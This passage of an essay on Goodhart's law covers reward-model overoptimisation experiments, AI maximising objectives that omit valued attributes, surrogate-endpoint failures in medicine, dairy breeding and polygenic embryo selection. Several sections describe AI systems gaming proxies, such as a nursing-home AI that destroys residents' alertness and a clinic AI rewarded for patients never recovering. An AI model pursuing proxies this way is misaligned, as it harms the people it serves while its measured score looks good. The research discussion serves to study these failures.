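An error is heavy-tailed if larger values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when someone accepts only options that score above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options, so the selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail is light enough, and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the expected true value keeps rising.

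Kwa and colleagues assume that the error is independent of the true value, which they admit seems false in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop that assumption. They find that dependence doesn't change the kind of result when the error and the true value both have light tails, but with heavy-tailed error they construct a case in which further optimisation lowers the true value. A marker's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in a large search, because it hardly reflects the rare errors that determine which candidate is selected.

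Gao and colleagues also tested this in an experiment. They used a large language model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. They then generated up to 60,000 answers to a question and picked the one that a small model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

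*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the original system's usual answers, and *α* and *β* depend on the small model. The benefit peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is gone at twice that distance. Small models that had learned from more comparisons held up better.

Drug developers would want to know where that peak lies for their own marker. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that researchers often take the proxy as given without asking how much optimisation the data behind it can support.

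### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also fail without any measurement error, because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a model in which people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Within those limits, the AI maximises an objective that covers only some of the attributes.

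If the optimisation settles down, every attribute that the measure omits provably ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the AI can sacrifice a little of it and use the resources to increase something the measure includes.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which this does unlimited harm, meaning that people's welfare falls below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to cause that harm.

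Suppose an AI manages care in a nursing home, where the residents' welfare is the sum of their strength and alertness. Limited staff time means that strength² + alertness² can't exceed 100. The designers tell the AI to maximise strength but forget to mention alertness.

| Stage | Strength | Alertness | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| The AI uses idle staff time for exercise classes | 8 | 6 | 14 |
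| It moves staff from conversation to exercise | 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| It reaches maximum strength | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The best possible total is 14.1, so the AI nearly reaches it before doing any harm. A manager who checked after the first stage would think the objective was good.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks the conditions of the second are too weak to show that harm will happen, because the omitted attribute may not be able to fall very far. If a law kept alertness from dropping below 5, the AI would finish with a total of 13.7, which is better than the start. He also thinks the conditions are too strong, because they exclude any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can fail in such cases too.

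Neth suggests a simpler condition. Optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than today if the proxy omits an attribute that is now above its minimum, and every possible outcome with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. The nursing home meets this condition because residents with no alertness can't have a total above 10. If they had started with 4 of each, the AI would have left them better off. The condition seems realistic for health, since few people would give up all their alertness for any gain in strength. But it covers only the final outcome, not how soon the harm begins.

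Adding the missing attribute to the objective may not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that values everything people value but trades these things off at different rates. If the nursing home's AI gave strength ten times the weight of alertness, it would finish with a total of 10.9, still worse than at the start. In a health service, the weights behind QALYs set such rates. Cross and colleagues also show that a measure can agree with people's judgements in almost every possible situation and still rank the worst one highest. But they prove only that such measures exist, and they expect the most natural measures that pass a demanding test to be well aligned with what people want.

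Designers can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal. In a model from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an AI gets a twentieth of the full reward for being at an intermediate step, and it gets the most reward by staying there. A clinic's AI that received a large reward for each cure and a small one for each check-up might similarly get more reward from patients who never quite recover, because cured patients stop coming.

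### When better markers meant more deaths

In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the reasoning. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, which can turn into fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Suppressing the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

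The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that it enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Encainide or flecainide was given to 755 patients, and a placebo to 743. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, when 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. Patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 4.5. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs did suppress the extra beats. Researchers also stopped a follow-up trial of a third drug because of excess deaths.

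*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. CAST is an example of the causal one, in which a measure is correlated with an outcome but changing the measure doesn't produce the outcome. Extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs didn't repair the damage, and they sometimes caused fatal rhythms. The trial tested only a few drugs, so this failure didn't require a search through millions of compounds.

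Torcetrapib failed in a similar way. People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and the drug company Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise it. Its main trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, the drug had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, or "bad" cholesterol, by 25%. But 93 people on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 of those taking only a statin, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in December 2006. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and affected hormones, and cholesterol tests don't detect either effect.

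The side effects may explain the deaths, but a later trial still suggests that HDL is a poor target. In that trial, 30,449 people took either a related drug, anacetrapib, or a placebo. Anacetrapib doubled HDL but reduced major coronary events by only 9%, about what doctors would expect from its effect on non-HDL cholesterol alone.

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has been a much better surrogate endpoint. An American trial published in 1997 compared two drugs with the same two plus a third, indinavir, in 1,156 patients with advanced infection. The three-drug combination suppressed the virus much better. After a median of 38 weeks, 6% of patients on three drugs had developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two. The death rates were 1.4% and 3.1%.

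Viral load works well as a marker because the virus causes the disease and the drugs help by stopping it from multiplying. Untreated patients also became ill quickly, so researchers could compare viral load with illness and death within a year or so. It doesn't measure side effects, though, so a drug that cleared the virus but destroyed the liver would get a perfect score.

### What ageing clocks measure

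The most widely used ageing clocks are epigenetic clocks, which measure chemical tags (methylation) at particular sites on DNA. Researchers train a program on a large group of people to find which patterns of tags go with age or death, then use it to estimate a new person's age or risk of death, usually from a blood sample.

*When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve epigenetic clocks. Older clocks, such as the one Steve Horvath built from 353 sites, predict how long a person has been alive. This is an odd goal for medicine, because a perfect clock of this kind would give the same result for a fit seventy-year-old and a dying one. Newer clocks predict the risk of death or how fast the body is declining.

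Some clocks are also noisy. Retesting the same person can change the result by 0.9 to 2.4 years with older versions, but by only 0.3 to 0.8 years with revised ones.

Borrus and colleagues re-examined three studies in which one clock had fallen significantly after a treatment, and calculated the other eleven clocks for the same people. No other clock confirmed the result in any study. In data from 14 women who had taken folic acid and vitamin B12 for two years, ten of the eleven moved in the opposite direction.

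Researchers can get such results by chance if they have many clocks to choose from. If twelve unrelated clocks each had a 5% chance of a false positive, a useless treatment would produce at least one 46% of the time. Real clocks overlap, so the true figure is lower, but an AI could try thousands of combinations of clocks and treatments.

Several clocks sometimes move in the same direction. At least four rose after major surgery, after cancer treatment and after COVID. At least five fell after each of two Mediterranean diets and after a treatment programme for heavy drinkers. Borrus and colleagues recommend trusting a result more when several clocks agree, especially the less noisy ones and those that predict death or the pace of ageing.

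Agreement between clocks still doesn't prove that ageing has changed. The clocks rose within a day of surgery, which is probably too fast for lasting ageing to be the cause. When Borrus and colleagues adjusted for changes in the mix of blood cells, the typical effect of surgery shrank by 77% and the effects of the diets by about a third. The mix of cells can be a sign of health, and the clocks' ability to predict death partly depends on it. But a drug could lower a clock by changing the mix of white cells without making anyone live longer. *Natural-Product-Derived Antioxidants and DNA Methylation-Based Epigenetic Aging* adds inflammation and nutrition to the short-term changes that can shift a clock.

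According to *Turning back time*, the treatments reported to lower the newer clocks already include endurance exercise, a statin, a GLP-1 drug, omega-3 supplements, multivitamins and ketamine infusions. Some of these probably improve health, but it would be surprising if all of them slowed ageing.

Genetic evidence also suggests that the clocks mostly track ageing without measuring its causes. *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)* cites a study that used inherited differences between people to look for methylation sites that affect healthspan or lifespan. No existing clock contained significantly more of these sites than expected by chance. A clock can still predict death well without them, just as extra heartbeats can warn of a damaged heart. But doctors who use treatments to lower such a clock's reading might repeat the mistake that CAST exposed.

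A larger comparison, *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, covers 51 studies and 16 clocks. The clocks trained to predict death or the pace of ageing responded most strongly to treatments and agreed best with one another. This makes them the best candidates for trials, although a strong response doesn't show that they respond to the right thing. Borrus and colleagues point out that no treatment has definitively extended human lifespan, so nobody can test that directly yet.

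This is a problem for Amodei, who hopes for markers of ageing that resist Goodhart's law. No marker can be reliable for every possible treatment, because a treatment can always affect something the marker doesn't measure. A more realistic aim is a marker that works for a known class of treatments and a known amount of searching among them.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to use several measures. If researchers average four clocks with equally large, independent errors, the real share of an apparent gain rises from 50% to 80%. If half of each clock's error variance is shared, it rises only to 62%, and adding more clocks could never raise it above 67%. Blood-based clocks probably do share errors. *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction* therefore recommends combining clocks with tests of what the body can do, such as walking speed, grip strength and the response to a vaccine.

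More tests cost more money, and someone has to decide how much each one counts, which could again lead to wrong trade-offs. Requiring all the measures to agree could also lead researchers to reject a good drug that affects only one part of ageing. And several measures can still miss the same harm. Torcetrapib, for example, improved both kinds of cholesterol but still harmed patients.

Researchers can also hold some outcomes back from the AI. They could have it design drugs to lower the age estimated by an ageing clock, then judge the drugs by falls, infections and deaths. Judging torcetrapib this way would have exposed its problem, despite its good cholesterol results. If the held-out measure is itself a proxy, such as grip strength, it becomes less useful once the AI sees the results and starts designing for them. Deaths don't have this weakness, but data on them take much longer to collect.

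That delay also affects which treatments companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study comparing blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA relies on short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. If regulators accepted only a fall in deaths as evidence that a drug works against ageing, companies might never pay for trials of many promising drugs.

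A third approach is to optimise less. Instead of taking the drug with the highest score, researchers could choose at random from the top 1%, a method known as quantilisation. In the earlier example with 10,000 drugs, about ten are faulty and have the highest scores. A random choice from the top 100 would have about a 10% chance of picking a faulty drug, and the expected true gain would be 3.4 years instead of zero. When the test has no such faults, though, quantilisation gives a smaller gain than taking the top drug, about 3.8 years instead of 5.4.

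*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems in general. In its model, a sufficiently capable AI that optimises a simple proxy causes a catastrophe, but if designers limit the AI's abilities enough, some proxy will produce an improvement. In biology, limiting the AI would mean giving up some of the speed that makes powerful AI attractive.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest making the AI keep the omitted attributes constant. In the nursing home, this would stop the AI at a total of 14, just short of the best possible outcome. They also show that people can keep gaining by updating the objective at regular intervals, provided the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for them to react. But as Neth points out, both methods require people to monitor the attributes they left out, and people often use a proxy because they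 can't measure everything that matters.

Neth suggests stopping optimisation when things start to get worse, even if nobody can measure by how much. A nursing home could do this within weeks, because relatives would notice that the residents had become less alert. This approach would work much less well for a drug that lowered an ageing clock at fifty and caused dementia at seventy, since by then people would have been taking it for twenty years.

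## Whether human traits have an optimum

A proxy is easier to check when its target is a definite state, such as a body temperature of 37°C. Height, temperament and intelligence may not have such a state. If there were a best human type, an AI could treat the differences between people as errors to correct. But if the best value of a trait depends on where people live, what they want or how many others share it, correcting those differences could do harm.

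### Why evolution hasn't done it already

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg proposed testing any enhancement by asking why, if it would be so good, people don't already have it. Natural selection has worked on the human body for a very long time, so a simple improvement that is still missing needs an explanation. An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), accepts three kinds of explanation.

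Human traits may no longer be at their optimum because conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it uses about 60%. When food was scarce, a larger or more active brain could have been fatal. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of babies' heads. People in rich countries now have plenty of food and can have caesarean sections. The benefits of a treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth might therefore outweigh its drawbacks today, even if they wouldn't have 50,000 years ago.

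Evolution may also have failed to give people a trait they want because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people often want something else. Many people would like to switch their fertility off at will, but genes that let them do so would have tended to die out. The lack of this ability therefore doesn't suggest that contraceptives have a hidden cost. It is harder to explain in this way why people don't have better eyesight, because they want it and it also helps them survive. If doctors find an easy way to improve eyesight, they should look for a hidden cost.

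The remaining explanation is that evolution couldn't produce the trait. For example, no animal can grow titanium bones. Natural selection also works in small steps, so it can get stuck if the next step makes things worse. A smaller appendix seems to become infected more often, so evolution may have been unable to get rid of it gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one operation. Evolution is also slow. If a gene variant raises reproductive success by 0.1%, it takes about 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population.

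The test is more useful for choosing what to study than for predicting what will work. Many people have a strong appetite for rich food, probably because food was once scarce. That explanation suggested that reducing appetite could be safe, but not how to do it. In 2021 Bostrom and colleagues noted that heavy investment in treating obesity had brought limited success. GLP-1 drugs have since done much better. Plausible stories about ancestral life are also easy to invent. For example, someone might argue that people sleep mainly to save energy, so well-fed people could safely take drugs to sleep less. Bostrom and colleagues advise caution there, because sleep has other functions that scientists don't understand well.

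### Genes with several effects

Many genes influence more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes pleiotropy as the norm and models what would happen if doctors could edit many variants in an embryo at once. One variant it considers is APOE ε4, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but also seems to protect small children from diarrhoea. That protection matters much more where the water is dirty. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that doctors might one day give people the variant in childhood and silence it later.

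Sometimes the best result comes from a combination of two versions of a gene. A child with one copy of the sickle-cell variant has some protection against malaria, but a child with two copies has sickle-cell disease. Suppose malaria kills 10% of children with no copies, sickle-cell disease kills 90% of those with two, and children with one copy escape both. Natural selection would then hold the variant at a frequency of 10%:

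| Copies | Share of children | Deaths, as a share of all children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 8.1% |
| One | 18% | 0 |
| Two | 1% | 0.9% |

In total, 9% of children die, compared with 10% if the variant didn't exist. If every child had exactly one copy, none of them would die of either cause. Natural reproduction can't keep a population in that state, because on average a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies. Bostrom and colleagues point out that parents could maintain it by screening embryos, but their descendants would have to keep screening. In a country without malaria, the best number of copies is zero, so no version of this gene is best for people in general.

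### When the best type depends on other people

Immune cells detect an infection partly through HLA proteins, which display fragments of germs on the surface of infected cells. People inherit different versions of these proteins, and each version displays some fragments better than others. Germs that escape the common versions spread most easily, so a version can protect people because it is rare.

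Suppose each person's yearly risk of a dangerous infection is 40% multiplied by the share of people with the same immune type. If everyone has the same type, everyone's risk is 40%. With two equally common types the risk falls to 20%, and with ten to 4%. No type is better than the others, and the best population is an even mixture. If parents all followed the same AI's advice and chose whichever type was currently safest, that type would soon become common and dangerous.

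Evolution can also maintain a mix of traits that nobody would choose. Bostrom and colleagues mention a theory that sociopathy persisted because people who exploit others do well when rare but badly when common. If that is right, the existence of sociopaths doesn't show that society is better off with them. Anyone defending variety in a trait has to explain how it benefits people.

Visscher and colleagues think fears about losing genetic diversity are mostly unfounded when editing targets common diseases. They argue that doctors would change a few variants and leave tens of thousands of others alone, and that societies now fight epidemics mainly with drugs and vaccines. This argument is good for heart disease but weaker for HLA genes, because variety elsewhere in the genome wouldn't replace variety in the few genes whose proteins display pieces of germs to immune cells.

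### Seventy years of dairy breeding

Dairy farming is one of the longest and best-recorded attempts to optimise a body. The average American cow gave about 2,100 kilograms of milk in 1944 and more than 9,000 in 2007. Better feed and care helped, but breeding accounts for roughly half of the increase since the 1960s.

Fertility fell over the same period. In New York herds, the share of first inseminations that led to pregnancy dropped from about 65% in 1951 to 40% in 1996. Larger herds and changes in management explain part of the decline, but some of the genes that raise milk yield also reduce fertility. This effect would be hard to see after one generation of selection, but it was visible after forty years. If the genetic correlation between the two traits is −0.3, and breeders select only for milk until its genetic level rises by four standard deviations, fertility falls by 1.2 standard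 deviations.

Breeders responded with a selection index, which adds up an animal's estimated genetic merit for several traits after multiplying each by a weight. The weight is normally the extra profit from improving that trait by one unit while the others stay the same. Imagine that a kilogram of milk is worth 10 cents and a percentage point of fertility is worth $12:

| Bull | Daughters' extra milk | Daughters' fertility | Value of milk alone | Value on the index |
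|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 kg | −3 points | $80 | $44 |
| B | 500 kg | +1 point | $50 | $62 |

A farmer who looked only at milk would choose bull A, while the index favours bull B.

The US Department of Agriculture's first such index, in 1971, counted only milk and fat. The department added protein in 1976, the length of a cow's productive life and a sign of udder infection in 1994, and fertility and ease of calving in 2003. The combined weight on milk, fat and protein fell from 100% in 1971 to about 55% in 2003 and 35% in 2010, while the weight on fertility rose from 7% in 2003 to 11% in 2010. The genetic decline in fertility stopped and then reversed. From 2009, DNA tests helped by letting breeders judge bulls while they were calves. Cows still haven't regained the fertility they had in the 1960s.

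Restoring fertility didn't require giving up much milk. With a correlation of −0.3 between the two traits, breeders who selected animals to hold fertility constant would still make about 95% of the progress in yield, provided they could measure both traits equally well. In practice they can't, because chance and management affect fertility much more than yield. Breeders therefore need records from many daughters to assess fertility, and for decades they had good data on milk but poor data on fertility. The damage came largely from what breeders measured and rewarded, and only partly from an unavoidable trade-off.

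Even with a good index, no cow is best for every farm. New Zealand's cows mostly eat grass and need to calve together in early spring. The country's national index penalises heavy cows, and large North American Holsteins have often had trouble getting pregnant on its pastures. Index weights also change with prices. American breeders stopped giving milk volume a positive weight of its own when buyers began paying mainly for fat and protein.

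Breeding from a few excellent animals also risks spreading harmful mutations. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had about 16,000 daughters and over two million great-granddaughters. He carried a mutation that kills calves in the womb if they inherit two copies. Researchers later estimated that it had caused about half a million lost pregnancies, costing some $420 million. The extra milk from his genes was worth far more than that, so the industry still gained overall, but parents wouldn't weigh lost pregnancies against other gains in this way.

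Farmers can set the weights because they sell the milk, and a cow's suffering counts in the index only if it costs them money. An index for children would also need a weight for each trait, but market prices couldn't provide those weights. As with QALYs, somebody would have to decide how much a slightly better memory is worth compared with slightly less anxiety.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

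Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already rank their embryos by polygenic score. If they choose the top one of *n* embryos, the expected gain over an average embryo is about

*i*(*n*) · *r* · *σ* / √2.

Here *i*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, *r* is the correlation between the score and the trait, and *σ* is the trait's standard deviation. The √2 arises because all of a couple's embryos share the average of the parents' scores, so only half of the score's variance remains among them (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026, *PEStimate*).

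For ten embryos, *i* is about 1.54, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15. If the score explains 10% of the variation in IQ (*r*² = 0.10), the gain is 1.54 × 0.316 × 15 / 1.41, or about 5 points.

This assumes that the chosen embryo leads to a birth, but many healthy-looking embryos don't. Klausner and colleagues show that earlier estimates were too high because they ignored this. If each embryo has a 50% chance and the parents work down the ranking until one succeeds, the gains are smaller:

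| Share of IQ variation the score explains | Gain if the top embryo is born | Gain if half of transfers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 3.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 10% | 5.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 14% | 6.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 19% | 7.1 points | 5.2 points |

The top row uses the accuracy of a score available when *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* appeared. That essay treats 14% as the most that any score of this kind could explain within families. It notes that the resulting gain of 6 points is smaller than the 8 points by which one person's result typically changes between two tests a month apart. Parents would be unlikely to notice the gain in one child, but it would still have some value because random changes cancel out across many children.

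The bottom row corresponds to a commercial claim. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, began offering embryo comparisons in June 2025. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that the company predicts height, eye colour and intelligence as well as about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that its September 2026 model explained about 19% of cognitive variation in a test on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. Nucleus calculates that the highest-scoring of ten embryos would average 14.3 IQ points more than the lowest-scoring one and about 7.2 points more than an average one. The second figure, which matches the formula, is the better measure of the service's benefit, because parents who didn't use it would get an average embryo rather than the worst one.

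The 19% figure could be consistent with the essay's limit of 14%, because short intelligence tests are noisy. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, a score that explains 12% of the variation in test results explains 20% of the variation in the underlying ability, which is presumably what parents care about. But the score would still leave most of the difference between siblings unexplained. With a 5-point average gain, the chosen child would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about 64% of the time.

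Independent tests support this caution. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, 2019) estimated that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores available at the time would produce gains of about 2.5 centimetres in height and 2.5 IQ points. The study also examined 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven of these families and was shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

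In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, concluded that Nucleus hadn't shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. It recommended that the company change or drop some of its claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had said in December 2025 that clinics shouldn't yet offer polygenic screening as a service.

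Companies have a better case for screening embryos for disease than for IQ, particularly in families with a high risk. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says the company's scores for 17 diseases are ready for use. Klausner and colleagues, who don't sell a test, give the example of a couple who have a diabetic child and high genetic scores of their own. Choosing among five embryos would reduce the next child's risk of type 1 diabetes from 4.45% to 2.24%. About 45 such couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case. For a couple in which one parent has schizophrenia, the risk would fall from 7.95% to 6.43%, which would prevent one case for every 66 couples.

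Such percentages can exaggerate the benefit when a disease is only the extreme end of a scale. *Science fictions* gives the example of severe obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40. Selecting among ten embryos might reduce the number of cases by nearly 45% while lowering the average index by only about one point. Someone whose index falls from 41 to 40 no longer counts as a case but has almost the same health problems. Cancer is different, because a person either has a tumour or doesn't.

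Selection on this scale is too weak to repeat the dairy breeders' mistake in one generation. A gain of 5 IQ points is a third of a standard deviation, so its side effects on correlated traits should also be small. Parents could reduce these side effects further by selecting on an index of several traits, but each trait would improve less. With four unrelated traits of equal weight, each would improve half as much as if parents selected on it alone.

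### Editing many variants at once

Selection can use only the variants the parents already have, whereas editing could add others. Visscher and colleagues calculated what would happen to the lifetime risk of five diseases if doctors changed the ten most useful known variants for each:

| Disease | Average risk now | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
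| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

In the liability threshold model, everyone has a liability to a disease, which follows a bell curve, and people above a threshold become ill. If 10% of people get diabetes, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Cutting a person's risk from 10% to 0.2% means lowering their expected liability by about 1.6 standard deviations. Using a good genetic score for diabetes to choose the best of ten embryos would lower it by about 0.5 standard deviations, which would reduce the risk to 3% or 4%.

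Editing has such a large effect on diabetes and heart disease because some rare variants protect strongly against them. Most people have no copies of these variants, while an edited embryo would have two. No similar variants are known for depression. In some cases, selecting embryos reduces risk nearly as much as editing them. Replacing APOE ε4 with a protective version would reduce the average risk of Alzheimer's to 2.9%, while selecting embryos without ε4 would reduce it to 3.2%.

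These calculations of what editing could do take current genetic findings at face value, which is probably a mistake. Visscher and colleagues assume that every variant on their list causes the difference in risk, but many may only sit close to the variant that does. If the two most important variants for heart disease turned out not to affect risk themselves, the predicted reduction, measured as the old risk divided by the new one, would shrink by about 70%. Editing tools can also damage DNA elsewhere, and doctors can't yet make so many precise changes in an embryo, though Visscher and colleagues think that might be possible in about thirty years.

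The side effects of rare protective variants are also hard to study because so few people have two copies. If a variant makes up 1% of the copies of a gene in a population, only about one person in 10,000 has two, and almost nobody has two copies of several such variants. *Heritable polygenic editing* warns that the effects of new combinations on an embryo's development are very hard to predict. It also notes that variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has been removing them. The evolutionary test applies here too, since a variant that is rare because it is new and hasn't had time to spread is much less worrying than one that is rare because it usually does harm.

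A comment in the same issue of *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), argues that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Visscher and colleagues don't propose to start soon either. They would begin with single-gene diseases that kill in early childhood, where an edit could save a life, and move to common diseases only after long follow-up. They also suggest limiting edits to combinations of variants that already occur in people. They estimate that one person in two billion has all ten protective variants against Alzheimer's, so a few such people may be alive today.

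### Far outside the observed range

A polygenic score adds up many small genetic effects, and the sum can't stay accurate at extreme values. For height, researchers have found about 12,000 variants, which together give a score with a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres. Suppose, for simplicity, that the variants all have equal effects and that both versions of each are equally common. The score would then put a person with every height-increasing version 155 standard deviations, or about six metres, above average. Bones and hearts would fail long before a person reached that height, but the score doesn't indicate at what height they would fail.

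Beren Millidge discusses IQs of 300 or more, which raise the same problem because they also come from simple addition. He considers making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells, creating huge numbers of embryos, and repeating the selection for several generations in the laboratory before anyone is born. An IQ of 300 is over 13 standard deviations above average, while only about eight people alive today would be even six above. Selecting on a score might also favour variants that raise IQ in the normal range in a way that becomes harmful when taken much further, which is a biological case of Goodhart's law.

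Dairy breeding partly answers this. Breeders added up genetic effects in the same way and raised milk yields far beyond those of the original herds. Visscher and colleagues also report that most genetic variation in people and laboratory animals seems to be additive. But the breeders re-estimated the effects each generation from living cows' records, and they still took decades to deal with the loss of fertility, which was fairly easy to see. A comparable loss of empathy or mental stability would be harder to measure.

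Millidge also argues that people with such abilities would soon dominate science and the economy, so everyone else would depend on their values. He thinks this problem is harder to solve than the same problem with AI. Society couldn't copy people, restore earlier versions of them, or read their thoughts as developers can often read an AI's written reasoning. Each enhanced child would also have to turn out well separately. If a tenth of them grew up to be brilliant sociopaths, society would have no acceptable way to undo the mistake.

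The differences between people may also be an advantage. Every copy of an AI would share its hidden flaws, but a thousand enhanced people with different genes and parents would be unlikely to share one, so the honest ones could expose those who weren't. Enhanced children would also grow up slowly among ordinary people, and Kaarel's argument that small changes in people cause small changes in values would apply to the early generations. Millidge grants that the first children would give society ten to twenty years' warning. His argument is strong against a rapid jump to IQs of 300 but weak against a gain of 5 points.

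Parents could go further in small steps, with researchers checking each generation in adulthood and revising the scores before the next. If each step added 5 points, an increase of 45 points would take nine generations, or more than two centuries. Repeated selection in the laboratory might take only a few years, but no one would grow up between rounds, so researchers couldn't check whether the scores still worked.

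## The argument that competition would erode any target

A family, company or country that skipped the slow checks on each enhanced generation could get ahead of those that did them. Competition could erode any target in this way, even a well-chosen one, because those who give it up have an advantage over those who keep it.

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this objection in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". He imagines rats that reach an empty island full of food and have plenty of time for art. Once their descendants have filled the island, the rats that give up art to spend longer looking for food survive more often. Eventually art disappears, although no rat decided to abolish it. Alexander thinks this can happen whenever people can trade something they value for a competitive advantage. Once everyone has made the trade, they have all lost what they valued and no longer have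 an advantage over each other.

He thinks four things have held this process back: spare resources, physical limits, markets and elections that reward satisfying people, and agreements that people enforce. He expects technology to weaken all four. Control over biology would weaken the physical limits directly. An employer gains little from demanding twenty-hour days while people need sleep, but could gain a lot if a drug removed that need.

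The objection combines several mechanisms that rest on different assumptions, so one of them can fail while another still works.

### Races for position

Suppose two families, A and B, each have a child, and the children will compete for the same job. Enhancing a child lowers the family's welfare by 2 units, counting money, medical risk and side effects. Getting ahead of the other child raises it by 5 units, and falling behind lowers it by 5. In each cell of the table, family A's result comes first.

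| | B doesn't enhance | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't enhance** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **A enhances** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

Family A ends up 3 units better off by enhancing, whatever family B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore enhance, neither child ends up ahead, and each family is 2 units worse off than if neither had enhanced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When the next enhancement becomes available, the families can lose another 2 units in the same way.

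In the example, enhancement helps the child only by putting them ahead. But a stronger immune system might be worth 4 units to a child whatever the neighbours have. Both families would then finish 2 units better off, and competition would have encouraged something worthwhile. A race makes both families worse off only if enhancement costs more than its direct benefit but less than the direct benefit and the advantage combined.

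Some changes also help other people, and families may then choose too little enhancement rather than too much. Suppose a treatment against infection costs a family 2 units, benefits its own child by 1 and protects another family's child by 3. Neither family would buy it out of self-interest, although each would gain 2 units if both did. Health enhancements often have this problem. Intelligence is a mixed case, since a cleverer child may take a job from someone else but may also make discoveries that benefit everyone.

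*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. It suggests that niceness could win if people were only 95% selfish. That much concern for others wouldn't stop the race in the table. If family A counted B's losses at a twentieth of its own, enhancing would still gain it 3 units and cost it the equivalent of 0.25. A would hold back only if it counted B's losses at more than 60% of its own.

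A little concern for others could still help people maintain a ban on the race. Even selfish families would prefer a ban that bound them both, since each would get 0 instead of −2. But someone has to report the families that cheat, and people who care slightly about their neighbours are more likely to take the trouble.

### Types that spread

Unlike a race, which changes what people choose, selection changes the mix of people in a population. A type of person becomes more common if it leaves more descendants than other types, even if nobody admires or imitates it.

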